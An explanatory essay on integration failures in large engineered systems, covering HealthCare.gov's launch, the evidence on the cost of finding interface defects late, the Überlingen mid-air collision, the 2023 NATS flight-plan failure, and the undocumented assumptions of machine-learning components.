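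CMS awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to HHS OIG's purchasing audit, *Federal Marketplace*. CGI Federal built the core system, which decided whether applicants were eligible and enrolled those who were. QSSI built the system for creating accounts and a data hub that checked applicants' details with other agencies. Terremark supplied most of the computing capacity.

The people involved disagreed about who was supposed to join these parts together. CMS's technical leaders thought the agency was the integrator. But The Washington Times (2015) reported that one CMS official had told the inspector general that the integrator was CGI Federal, which did not see itself that way. When investigators asked which division of CMS led the project, staff named four different ones, and some named vacant positions.

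QSSI planned the account system's capacity on the belief that visitors could look at insurance plans without an account, using a tool that CMS called "anonymous shopper". The tool would have required an account too, and CMS postponed it anyway, so every visitor had to go through QSSI's system, but nobody had told QSSI. An integrator with a model of the whole site could have found the problem just by tracing a visitor's path through it.

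CMS had several opportunities to stop or change course:

| When | Warning or check | What CMS did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | The White House's chief information officer advised appointing a chief executive for the project | Gave the job to its chief operating officer in early 2013, on top of other duties and without a formal announcement |
| March 2013 | Planned review of whether the core system was ready | Moved the review to September |
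| July 2013 | A simple feature for creating accounts had 105 defects | Started cutting planned functions in August |
| September 24 | The chief information security officer warned that security testing was inadequate | The head of CMS signed a six-month authorisation |
| September 26 | A limited test showed that the site could handle far fewer users than planned | Asked Terremark to double the capacity within three days |

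The parts arrived too late for a complete end-to-end test. At a House hearing that October, contractors said such testing had begun only about two weeks before launch. *Healthcare.gov* (2014), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that CMS had launched the site without verifying that it met its performance requirements.

HHS OIG found no sign that anyone at CMS had seriously discussed a delay. Some staff believed the law required the site to open on October 1, but the law required insurance coverage to be available by January 1, 2014, and the department had chosen the opening date. CGI Federal did not ask for more time because the White House had publicly committed to the date. An integrator appointed by CMS might therefore have been unable to refuse to proceed, even if its contract gave it the right to.

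On the first day, 250,000 people tried to use the site at once, five times as many as CMS had expected. It began to fail within two hours, and only six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day.

### How much was the missing integrator to blame?

GAO blamed the rising costs and delays mainly on changing requirements, which poor oversight made worse. HHS OIG considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical failure and thought clear leadership alone might have corrected many of the other failures.

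Much evidence supports GAO's explanation. CMS hired the main contractors in September 2011, before it knew how many states or people the site would serve. In February 2013 it was still deciding which benefits plans had to cover, and that June it was still settling the form for Medicaid applications. A Supreme Court case that could have overturned part of the law slowed the regulations until June 2012. An integrator could not have hurried the court or the states, but it could have set a date after which nobody could change the requirements, as several CMS employees later said someone should have done. CMS had a board for approving changes, but it often cancelled its meetings, and staff sometimes bypassed it.

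Some of the faults were also inside a single part. In certain cases CGI Federal's software asked its database for information more than 100 times when one or two requests would have been enough, and a CMS employee estimated that the records were ten times the ideal size. Compared with two requests of the ideal size, that meant moving about

(100 / 2) × 10 = 500

times as much data. CGI Federal had also warned CMS that it lacked experience with the database, which CMS told it to use. QSSI used the same database for the data hub without reporting the same difficulties, apparently because it hired enough specialists. Testing the core system by itself could have found this fault, though an integrator might have insisted on such a test earlier.

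The missing integrator therefore explains the confusion over accounts, the lack of a full test and how little CMS knew about the state of its own project. It does less to explain the late policy decisions and the quality of CGI Federal's code. With a good integrator, the site would probably still have been slow and incomplete on October 1, but CMS would have known much more about what it was about to launch.

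### How CMS repaired the site

After the launch, CMS and its contractors at first worked from separate command centres, each watching its own systems. Nobody could see the state of the whole site. A member of the repair team said that they often learned from CNN that the site was down.

On October 22 the department announced a new manager for the repair. Engineers from leading technology companies joined the effort, and CMS hired QSSI as systems integrator. In late October, the teams started moving to QSSI's offices in Columbia, Maryland, where managers assigned work by skill and availability rather than by employer. CMS called this a "badgeless" culture. The team bought tools for monitoring the entire site and repaired the existing code because rewriting it would have taken too long. The board that approved changes eventually met every day.

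The site improved quickly. It was available 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% by the end of the month, when it could handle over 35,000 users at once. That was still far fewer than had tried to use it on the first day, so the team also built an online waiting room for busy periods. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. The estimated value of six main contracts had meanwhile grown from $464 million to $824 million.

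HHS OIG reports general agreement that hiring QSSI as the new integrator improved coordination. But QSSI was formally an adviser, and several layers of managers shared authority during the repair. Senior officials even promised a date for fixing the site without consulting the CMS leaders at the command centre. Within a few weeks, the project also gained excellent engineers, more computers and the full attention of the White House. The repair is good evidence that people could fix the site once they worked from a shared understanding of it, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having an integrator.

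CMS itself was convinced that the marketplace needed an integrator, and it kept the role after the emergency. For the next enrolment period, it also appointed a chief executive for the marketplace, cut about half of the requested new features and set October 7, 2014, as the last day for changing code, except to fix faults. QSSI scheduled use of the shared test systems. Booz Allen (2015) announced in August 2015 that it was taking over as integrator.

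### Comparable projects with other results

Dividing the work between companies or countries does not always cause such trouble. Airbus had built aircraft in several countries since the 1970s, and Japanese companies made about a fifth of the Boeing 777's structure. Boeing delivered the first 777 in May 1995, on the date it had planned five years earlier. All the designers used the same three-dimensional model, and Japanese engineers worked alongside Boeing's near Seattle. Boeing also kept much more control over the design than it did on the 787. However, the 777 was mostly aluminium, and its engineers knew that material much better than the 787's engineers knew theirs.

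The Airbus A350 is a fairer comparison on materials, because it has a carbon-fibre fuselage and outside partners designed large parts of it. After the A380, Airbus made its partners work from a common digital model. The first A350 was about 18 months late, compared with 40 months for the 787. New materials may well explain an 18-month delay, but they don't seem enough to explain a 40-month one. Airbus could also learn from Boeing's mistakes, so the difference is not all due to better integration.

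HealthCare.gov is best compared with the marketplaces that some states built to open on the same day. Kentucky and Connecticut each hired the consulting firm Deloitte as integrator, and their sites worked fairly well from the start. A fixed date and a new law therefore did not make failure inevitable, though these two sites served far fewer people than HealthCare.gov. Oregon acted as its own integrator, and its site never opened to the general public. Massachusetts did hire an integrator, CGI, the parent company of CGI Federal, but its site failed too.

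## When interface defects are found and what they cost

The companies that built HealthCare.gov began testing the whole site only about two weeks before it opened. Few projects wait that long, but even careful teams tend to discover interface defects near the end, when they join parts that have already passed their own tests. There is good reason to expect this delay, but only weak evidence that it can multiply the cost of a repair by a hundred or more, as many engineers believe.

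### Why parts pass their own tests

A team often has to test its part before the neighbouring part exists. It therefore writes a stand-in based on its own understanding of the neighbouring part, such as a small program that sends made-up data. If that understanding is wrong, the team's part and the stand-in contain the same error, so the test passes.

Suppose one team builds a wind sensor that reports in knots, and another builds a display that expects metres per second. The sensor team tests with a receiver that expects knots, and the display team tests with invented readings in metres per second. Every test passes, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the mismatch. When the teams connect the two, the display shows a wind of 20 knots as 20 metres per second, nearly twice its actual speed.

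In *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, Perry and Stieg (1992) surveyed the faults reported during the testing of one release of an AT&T system with at least a million lines of code. Testers checked separate portions first and then the whole system in a laboratory. They found most of the requirements, design and coding faults in the second stage, partly because they were looking hardest then. The developers kept no record of faults they had caught before testing began, so the survey somewhat overstates how late faults were found.

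### Joining parts all at once or step by step

The simplest plan is to finish all the parts and join them in one large test, which engineers call big-bang integration. If a test of ten parts fails, the fault could lie in any of 45 pairs, and several faults may hide each other. In incremental integration, engineers join two parts, test them, and then add and test the others one at a time. The tenth part adds at most nine new pairs. There are still 45 pairs in total, but each failure has fewer possible causes, and the teams find the first failures much earlier. But they have to build stand-ins for the missing parts and agree on an order of delivery.

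Software teams can go further with continuous integration. Programmers add their changes to a shared version of the program at least once a day, and a server automatically builds and tests it. If a test fails, the cause is probably in the last few hours of work. This requires good automatic tests of the joined parts, because testing each part only on its own, however often, would repeat the problem with the wind sensor.

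Hardware engineers use simulators because they can't rebuild an aircraft every day. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, they connect a real unit, such as a brake controller, to a computer that imitates the rest of the vehicle in real time. The test can reveal timing and wiring faults that a simulated controller would not have. But the simulated parts can be incomplete, as the simulated guidance units were in Ariane 5's tests.

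Simulators also take a lot of work to get right. In the AT&T survey, 19.1% of problem reports concerned the testing environment itself, slightly more than the 18.2% that concerned coding.

### How common are interface defects?

In *Software Errors and Complexity* (1982), Basili and Perricone sorted 215 errors from a roughly 90,000-line satellite planning program into five classes. Interface errors, the largest class at 39%, involved something outside a module that the module used, such as a shared block of data or a call to another routine. The percentage is based on 222 classifications because some errors fitted more than one class, and the researchers warned that another analyst might have sorted them differently.

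Modules with up to 50 executable lines had 16 errors per 1,000 lines, compared with 6.4 in modules of more than 200 lines. Basili and Perricone thought the most plausible explanation was that interface errors were spread evenly across modules, whatever their size. If so, dividing a program into more modules creates more places for such errors. But they also suspected that large modules still contained undetected errors.

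Dewayne Perry and Michael Evangelist reported a much higher share in a large real-time system, where 68% of the faults were interface faults, according to Perry and Stieg. Perry and Evangelist published their first results in 1985 and completed the analysis in 1987 in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*.

The share of faults attributed to interfaces depends heavily on what researchers count, so a higher share in larger systems may not mean that they have more interface trouble. In their survey, Perry and Stieg asked developers to choose among 22 types of design and coding fault. Only 11.4% chose "interface complexity", meaning a badly structured or incomprehensible interface. Several other types also concern relations between parts, including unexpected dependencies, poorly coordinated changes and violated communication rules. Including the six most obvious of these raises the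 share to about 33%.

Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft is even harder to compare with these. According to The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), she examined 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that engineers had found during integration and system testing and classed as safety-related. Lutz concluded that these errors came most often from requirements that did not match what the system needed and from misunderstandings of the software's interface with the rest of the system. Her sample left out harmless errors and those found earlier, so it shows what kind of dangerous error survives until integration but doesn't measure how common interface errors are overall.

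A 1991 study of four products also traced two major patterns of error to misunderstood interfaces, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022). Interface defects were common in the systems these researchers studied, but those systems are old, and a manager could not safely apply any single percentage to a new project.

### Does delay multiply the cost?

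The best-known cost figures come from the software engineer Barry Boehm. He reported in 1976 that defects cost more to fix the later they are found, and in a 1981 book he combined data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. For large projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before delivery. It rose less steeply for small projects.

Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, made similar estimates for NASA. They considered systems that combine hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. A third set of figures comes from System Architecture Virtual Integration (SAVI), a programme run by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), whose members include Boeing, Airbus and several US agencies. AVSI (2012) presented the figures in a chart. All three sets take the cost of fixing a defect at the start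 as 1:

| When engineers find the defect | Boehm | Stecklein and colleagues | AVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 5 | 3–8 | – |
| Coding, building or unit test | 10 | 7–16 | 5 |
| Integration and system test | 50 | 21–78 | 16–40 |
| Acceptance test or operation | – | 29 to over 1,500 | 110 |

Feiler, Hansson and colleagues (2009), in *System Architecture Virtual Integration*, summarised the avionics case by writing that 70% of faults enter early in development, while 80% stay undetected until integration testing or later. AVSI's chart divides the discoveries further, with 3.5% at the start, 16% in unit tests, 50.5% in integration tests, 9% in system tests and 20.5% in acceptance tests. The average cost of a fix is then

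0.035 × 1 + 0.16 × 5 + 0.505 × 16 + 0.09 × 40 + 0.205 × 110 ≈ 35

Almost two-thirds of this comes from the last fifth of the defects, so the result depends mostly on the figure of 110. The chart's sources include a 2002 government report on the economics of software testing and a textbook on software quality, so the figures look like general estimates for software rather than measured repair costs from aircraft programmes.

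*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that most writers who claim a steep rise in cost rely on Boehm's book or related work, and that the data behind the original studies are no longer available. The NASA study cites nine earlier sources as studies of error costs, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's used real project data and that several of the others were invented examples. The NASA study's own estimates are better supported because they draw partly on real NASA projects, although one of its three methods used a hypothetical project.

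The programmer Laurent Bossavit had made a similar complaint in his book *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*. He traced the citations for the rising cost curve to their origins and argued that much of the supposed evidence was second-hand or did not support the claim.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their time in minutes and the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. A typical requirements defect took 13 minutes to resolve in a requirements review, 33 minutes in integration testing and 24 minutes in system testing. Defects that arose in design or coding took about one and a half times as long to resolve in integration testing as in the first review. Nearly all of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and the largest clear increase was threefold.

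This is strong evidence against a universal law, but it covers a limited range of projects. The median project lasted about two months, and the data end before delivery. All the teams used the same disciplined method of planning and review, which may have kept costs down. The researchers did not separate minor defects from serious ones, and the projects were too varied to analyse particular types.

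### What could reconcile the figures

Part of the rise in cost per defect may come from how people calculate it. Suppose a test campaign takes 100 hours. If it finds 50 defects, the average is 2 hours per defect, but if it finds only 5, the average is 20. A project that removes most of its defects early can therefore appear to have very expensive late ones, even if they are no harder to fix than the early ones.

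Defects that survive until late may also have been harder to fix from the start. Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, found that most of the errors that lasted until late in large software projects were missing logic, where the code was simpler than the problem required. He considered persistent errors by far the most expensive kind. The average cost of late defects does not show what the same defects would have cost if found earlier.

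Delay matters most when other people have built on the mistake. Suppose an engineer needs one hour to correct a unit in an interface document that nobody has used yet. If ten teams have already built parts from the document, and each needs eight hours to change and retest its part, the total rises to 81 hours. If technicians must also spend 20 hours refitting each of 50 aircraft, the total is 1,081 hours, and a regulator may require new evidence as well. On a website with two affected teams and automatic tests, the same correction might take three hours.

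The AT&T survey offers some support for this. Fixes took six days or more for only 4% of faults in low-level logic, but for 27% of those due to complex interfaces and 38% of those due to unexpected dependencies. The figure for complicated code was 39%, so interfaces were not the only reason for long repairs. Testers found all these faults late, so the comparison is better evidence about the kind of fault than about the effect of finding faults late. Perry and Stieg added that AT&T's internal cost data were consistent with Boehm's, but they did not publish the data.

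Size and safety requirements do not make a steep rise inevitable. Menzies and colleagues cite a missile defence system with a million lines of code, where design changes took only about twice as much effort as changes to the code or tests. Boehm attributed this to the project's early work on architectural risks. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the basic architecture of something like an aircraft carrier may still be very expensive to change late. Smaller projects within it, such as radar displays, can change more freely if their interfaces are well defined. Interface decisions are therefore among the most likely exceptions to their result.

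The cost of repairing a defect is also different from the damage it causes if nobody finds it. Correcting the thruster software for Mars Climate Orbiter would have been cheap even during the flight. A project can therefore lose a spacecraft to an undetected defect even if late repairs cost no more than early ones.

### Integrating models before the parts exist

Virtual integration, or "integrate then build" in SAVI's slogan, is meant to find interface defects before anyone builds the parts. Each supplier delivers a model of its component, and the main manufacturer joins the models and checks them repeatedly as the design develops.

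The programme used the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard notation for describing hardware, software and the connections between them. Engineers attach properties to each component, such as its mass, power consumption, data types and timing. Because the notation has a precise meaning, software can calculate what happens when the components are joined.

Suppose a pilot's command has to move a control surface within 100 milliseconds. The suppliers declare 20 milliseconds for the sensor, 10 for the network, 30 for the flight computer and 25 for the actuator, a total of 85. The designers then move the control software to a shared, partitioned computer, where it may wait up to 20 milliseconds to run. The total can then reach 105, even though every supplier still meets the time it declared. The program can detect this as soon as someone changes the model. If timing, power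 and weight are modelled separately, the models may no longer describe the same aircraft.

In SAVI's first demonstration, engineers in the United States, France and Britain spent two months creating and analysing a model of an aircraft. Feiler and colleagues report that the method could detect mismatched units, inconsistent data formats and errors in how messages were mapped to a communication protocol. The demonstration showed that companies could share such a model, but not how much money they would save.

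The claimed savings go beyond the evidence. AVSI's *Virtual Integration* promises that the method will pay for itself on the first commercial aircraft. In a podcast, *System Architecture Virtual Integration*, Feiler put the saving at 26.1%, a figure that probably comes from the programme's financial model rather than a finished aircraft. He also claimed that a defect found during system integration testing costs 300 to 1,000 times as much to fix as one found at the start, far above the 16 to 40 times in AVSI's chart.

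The US Army has adapted the method for its own aircraft. *Joint Common Architecture (JCA) Demonstration Architecture Centric Virtual Integration Process (ACVIP) Shadow* (Boydston, Feiler and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which analysts examined requirements, safety and timing while other engineers carried out the demonstration. Such a "shadow" project is a better test than a financial forecast because people can compare the analysts' warnings with the problems that later appear. It still cannot measure the saving directly, since nobody builds the same system again without the warnings. The Software Engineering Institute (2023) reported that the cost of qualifying Army aircraft was still rising as software integration failures increased.

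Virtual integration also checks only what suppliers declare. It could have exposed Ariane 5's overflow only if someone had put the new trajectory into the model. By itself, it would not have caught the wrong unit on Mars Climate Orbiter, because the program did not follow its specification. Engineers also keep discovering requirements after a system enters service, as *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports for spacecraft, and a model made before construction cannot include those requirements.

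## Unplanned behaviour when independently run systems interact

Virtual integration depends on a main manufacturer that can require a model from every supplier. Nobody has that power over European air traffic, where airlines, control centres and equipment makers run their own systems and change them on their own schedules. A mid-air collision over Germany in 2002 and an air traffic system shutdown in Britain in 2023 both arose from combinations of these systems that nobody had examined closely enough.

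### Systems of systems

Engineers call a group of interacting, independently run systems a system of systems. *Architecting principles for systems-of-systems* (Maier, 1998) defined it by its members' operational independence, meaning they can do useful work on their own, and managerial independence, meaning their owners run them for their own purposes. An airline and a control centre have both properties, while an airliner's engine has neither. Maier thought "collaborative systems" would have been a better name.

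His original scheme had three classes, as Sommerville notes in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, and later writers added the "acknowledged" type. IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* separates the four by how much central authority there is:

| Type | Central authority | Who decides on a change to a member |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the members for a common purpose, though they keep some independence | The central manager |
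| Acknowledged | The members recognise common goals and a manager with limited authority | The member's owner, at the manager's request |
| Collaborative | The owners coordinate voluntarily | The member's owner, usually after talking to the others |
| Virtual | None | The member's owner |

Most of the methods in earlier sections, such as signed interface control documents, need someone with the authority to require them. *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, in the online systems engineering guide SEBoK, points out that in any system of systems other than the directed type, owners can decline to redesign their systems.

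Nobody can hold independently run systems to a fixed version either. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, on the 2002 collision, describes how collision-avoidance equipment spread. The United States required it on larger airliners from the end of 1993 and European countries from 2000, with exceptions until September 2001. Russia did not require it, so Russian airlines fitted it only to aircraft that flew to places where it was mandatory. Crews with very different experience of the equipment therefore shared the same airspace.

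### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour arises when systems are combined and is not described in any one system's specification. Suppose two tenants share an office. One sets a heater to run below 21°C, and the other sets an air conditioner to run above 19°C. Between 19°C and 21°C both machines run, wasting electricity. This behaviour is in neither manual, but anyone who compared the two settings could have predicted it.

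A joint model, which describes all the members together, can reveal behaviour that follows from what the owners already know. Like the models in virtual integration, it misses whatever nobody declared, and it goes out of date when an owner makes a change. If one tenant buys a new air conditioner with a different setting, the old comparison no longer applies. Showing that a failure is emergent does not show that nobody could have foreseen it, though people often use the word to suggest this.

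### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft by their radio replies. If two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. The table follows BFU's reconstruction:

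| Time (UTC) | Tu-154 | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | – |
| 21:34:56 | The crew start to descend as TCAS tells them to climb | TCAS tells the crew to descend, and they do |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledge it | The crew keep descending |
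| 21:35:10 | The crew keep descending | TCAS tells the crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The crew keep descending | The crew tell the controller about their TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the crew to climb faster | The crew keep descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Tu-154 descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed well below the 757 if the 757 had stayed level. If the Tu-154 had stayed level and the 757 had descended at the normal rate for a first TCAS advisory, the aircraft would have passed roughly 700 feet apart. These rough figures, based on the recorded descent rates, show that the danger came from combining two reasonable responses.

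The Tu-154 crew noticed the contradiction. A co-pilot with no official duties on the flight said that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The discussion ended when the controller told them a second time to descend.

Their manual did not settle which instruction took priority. It called following the controller's instructions the most important way to avoid a collision and TCAS an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, was not much clearer. One of its documents required pilots to avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, while another let them use their best judgement. Russia's own rule for converging aircraft required a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left to descend, and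 the 757 was on the left. Albright, in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, writes that ICAO's rules did not address such a conflict, but BFU's description of them as incomplete and partly contradictory is more accurate.

The controller did not know about the contradiction. ICAO told controllers not to redirect an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but the 757's crew could not report theirs for 23 seconds because the radio channel was busy. The Tu-154's crew never mentioned their advisory. TCAS could send its advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that link. The controller had also acted too late to keep the required separation. He was working alone because his employer had for years let one of the two night controllers rest when traffic was light.

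A joint model could have predicted this kind of conflict. TCAS coordinates with the other aircraft's TCAS and ignores what a controller says, so TCAS and the controller can easily give opposite instructions if they act at about the same time. This had already happened in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board came within 35 feet of each other, by Albright's account, after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. No model could have predicted the particular night or the busy radio channel, but engineers did not need those details to see that crews needed a clear rule about which instruction to follow.

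### STPA

Leveson developed a hazard analysis that looks for conflicts of this kind, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, such as two aircraft flying too close together. They then draw the control loops, showing who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous in any of four cases:

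- Nobody gives the command.
- Someone gives it.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they look for reasons why this might happen, including a controller's false beliefs about the situation. At Überlingen, two loops met in the same cockpit:

| Source of the command | Information it used | Information it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The controller in Zurich | Radar and the pilots' reports | TCAS advisories that no pilot had reported |
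| The Tu-154's TCAS | Both aircraft's altitudes, the distance between them, and the other TCAS unit's choice | The controller's instructions |

In answer to the second question, an instruction to descend is dangerous if TCAS has issued the same crew an advisory to climb. The controller might give the instruction anyway because he lacks the information in the last column. The analysis therefore leads to requirements for a rule about which command prevails and a link that shows advisories to controllers. This example benefits from hindsight, and a real analyst would have had many other commands to consider.

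Older methods concentrate on failures. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure-mode analysis, the analyst examines how each part could fail and what would happen next. BFU found no technical defect on either aircraft that contributed to the collision, so a list of broken parts would have missed it. A fault tree could have included a crew manoeuvring against an advisory, but only if the analyst had thought of it.

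The evidence that STPA finds more is mixed. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply all three methods to three systems, including an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took beginners longer. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and failure-mode analysis to a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results.

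Students are a poor substitute for experienced analysts, and results from a single car system are weak evidence about air traffic. Leveson and her colleagues have published comparisons that favour STPA more strongly, but they know the method unusually well and want it to succeed. A longer list of hazards also does not show that a method prevents more accidents. STPA seems worth using where several authorities can command the same thing, though analysts can draw the control loops only if each owner tells them how its system works.

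### The UK air traffic failure of 2023

At 08:32 on August 28, 2023, a public holiday in England, one flight plan stopped the NATS software that prepares flight data for British controllers. NATS is the main provider of air traffic control in the UK. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), commissioned an inquiry, published as *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

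The flight was going from Los Angeles to Paris. Its airline had submitted a valid plan to Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. Eurocontrol's system converted the plan to a European format, added more waypoints (named points along the route) and sent it to NATS with the original plan included. NATS's software then had to extract the British part of the route:

1. It used the longer list of waypoints to find where the flight would enter UK airspace, at APSOV, and where it would leave, at SITET.
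2. It found APSOV in the original plan, but SITET was not there. This was allowed, so it looked for the next waypoint after the exit.
3. That waypoint, ETRAT, was not in the original plan either.
4. The next was DVL, for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain a DVL, but this was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.
5. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software could not continue, so it shut itself off from the controllers' system to avoid sending them false data.

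The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped too. This was a common-mode failure, like the one on Ariane 5. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

A second problem kept the software from recovering when it was restarted. The message switch kept each flight plan it delivered until the processing software confirmed that it had finished. The software stopped before confirming that it had finished with this plan, so the switch sent the plan again after every restart. NATS's engineers knew each system well but not how the two worked together. More than four hours after the failure, they contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which found the solution within about 30 minutes.

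Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. Until then, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 or so in busy periods. The CAA estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 people, and its review panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident.

NATS argued that the combination was extremely hard to predict, because it required six conditions at once and the software had already processed over 15 million plans. That is reasonable for this particular route. But the aviation industry knew that thousands of waypoints shared names with others, and NATS's design document had described how to handle duplicates. The manufacturer missed that part when it wrote the code. NATS also owned both the message switch and the processing software, so it could have tested what happened when one plan repeatedly stopped the processing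 software. Much of the failure was therefore an ordinary integration problem, although independent owners supplied the unusual input.

### Remedies for independent owners

**Precedence rules** settle conflicts in advance. BFU concluded that TCAS allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it, FlightGlobal reported. In November 2003, ICAO told pilots to do so even if a controller says otherwise. At Überlingen, a rule that both crews follow the controller would also have worked, because the controller had not told the 757 to descend. But that rule would not help when a controller overlooks a conflict, which is the situation TCAS is for. The collision happened because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, so the owners all have to adopt the same rule. Engineers also made a later version of TCAS better at reversing its advisories when one crew does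 not comply.

**Published standards** let owners build compatible systems without negotiating with each other. ICAO's standards keep waypoints with the same name far apart, which helps pilots but did not help software that compared only the names. A receiving system has to handle every input the standard allows, because its owner cannot make senders avoid the difficult ones.

**Joint exercises** can show owners what they will need from each other in a failure. In 2023, NATS held its first conference call with airlines and airports more than three hours after the software stopped. The operator of several regional airports learned of the problem from the BBC. The review panel recommended regular rehearsals across the industry. These would probably have exposed the slow communication, but would be unlikely to reveal a software fault.

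**Degraded modes** keep part of a service running after a fault. NATS had four hours of stored flight data, manual entry and a way to limit traffic through Eurocontrol, which kept flights safe but reduced their number. NATS estimated that enough staff to replace 80% of the automatic processing would cost £10.75 million a year. Even if those staff prevented the whole loss, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years or so. The panel agreed that the expense was not justified.

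It thought the software should instead have set the faulty plan aside and continued with the others. NATS objected that the software could not tell whether one plan or many were faulty, so stopping was safest. But in June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version and found it would have sent this plan to staff for manual processing and kept running. The manufacturer had left out the necessary check when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had not known the check existed.

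## Learned components and the conditions they assume

The flight plan that stopped NATS's software was unusual, but an engineer could have described it in advance as a plan with two waypoints of the same name. A learned component's behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules, and engineers often cannot describe in advance the inputs it will handle badly. This makes it hard to specify the component's operating envelope, the range of inputs and conditions within which they know it works.

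### Why the limits are hard to state

Ariane 5's supplier could have declared the limit of its guidance unit in one line, and a program could have checked it with two comparisons. For an image classifier, the equivalent condition is roughly that a picture should resemble the training pictures, and nobody has a formula for that. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, allows

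256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁴⁰⁸²

different pictures. A program can easily check that every pixel lies between 0 and 255, but random noise would pass too.

A learned component usually gives no sign that it is operating outside the conditions it assumes. Ariane's software raised an exception, but a classifier that has to choose between "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "bicycle" will choose one of them for a picture of a sofa, and its answer will have the correct format. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) contrasts learned perception software with traditional sensors, whose limits engineers understand much better.

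Engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*), so when the conditions a learned component assumes are left undocumented, the reason is not simply carelessness.

### How assumptions cross the interface

Suppose a camera sends pictures to a classifier, which sends a label and a confidence score to the program that controls a car's brakes. An assumption can fail at several points without any change in the format of the messages:

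| What happens | Assumption that may be false |
|---|---|
| The camera's maker changes how it adjusts brightness | The training pictures still resemble what the camera sends |
| Engineers retrain the classifier, and it makes fewer mistakes overall | It still recognises everything the old version did |
| The classifier reports a confidence of 0.9 | The label is right nine times out of ten |
| The software hands control to the driver when it is unsure | The driver is watching and has time to act |

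The third assumption is often false because, as Dario and colleagues note, neural networks tend to be too confident when they are wrong. If labels with a score of 0.9 are wrong three times in ten, the brake program will make three times as many mistakes as its designers planned for.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google called this problem entanglement. A model learns to weigh all its inputs together, so a change to one input can alter how much every other input should count, which they summarized as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Even correcting an input can make a model's predictions worse. Suppose a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, and a model has learned to predict frost whenever the reading is below 2. If someone fixes the thermometer, the model will wrongly predict frost at 1 degree. Parnas's information hiding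 gives little protection here, because the model depends on the thermometer's error as well as its interface. The paper drew on the engineers' experience and did not measure how often this happens.

Lewis and colleagues looked at the people involved. A data scientist typically trains the model, a software engineer builds it into a product and an operations team runs it, and each may assume things that the others don't know. For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), they collected examples through interviews and a survey. They proposed that each group record its assumptions in a form that software can compare. One such check compares the training data with the data the system receives in use, using a chi-square test. Suppose 80% of the training pictures were bright and 20% dark, but 100 pictures from the running system include 60 bright and 40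 dark ones:

(60 − 80)² / 80 + (40 − 20)² / 20 = 25

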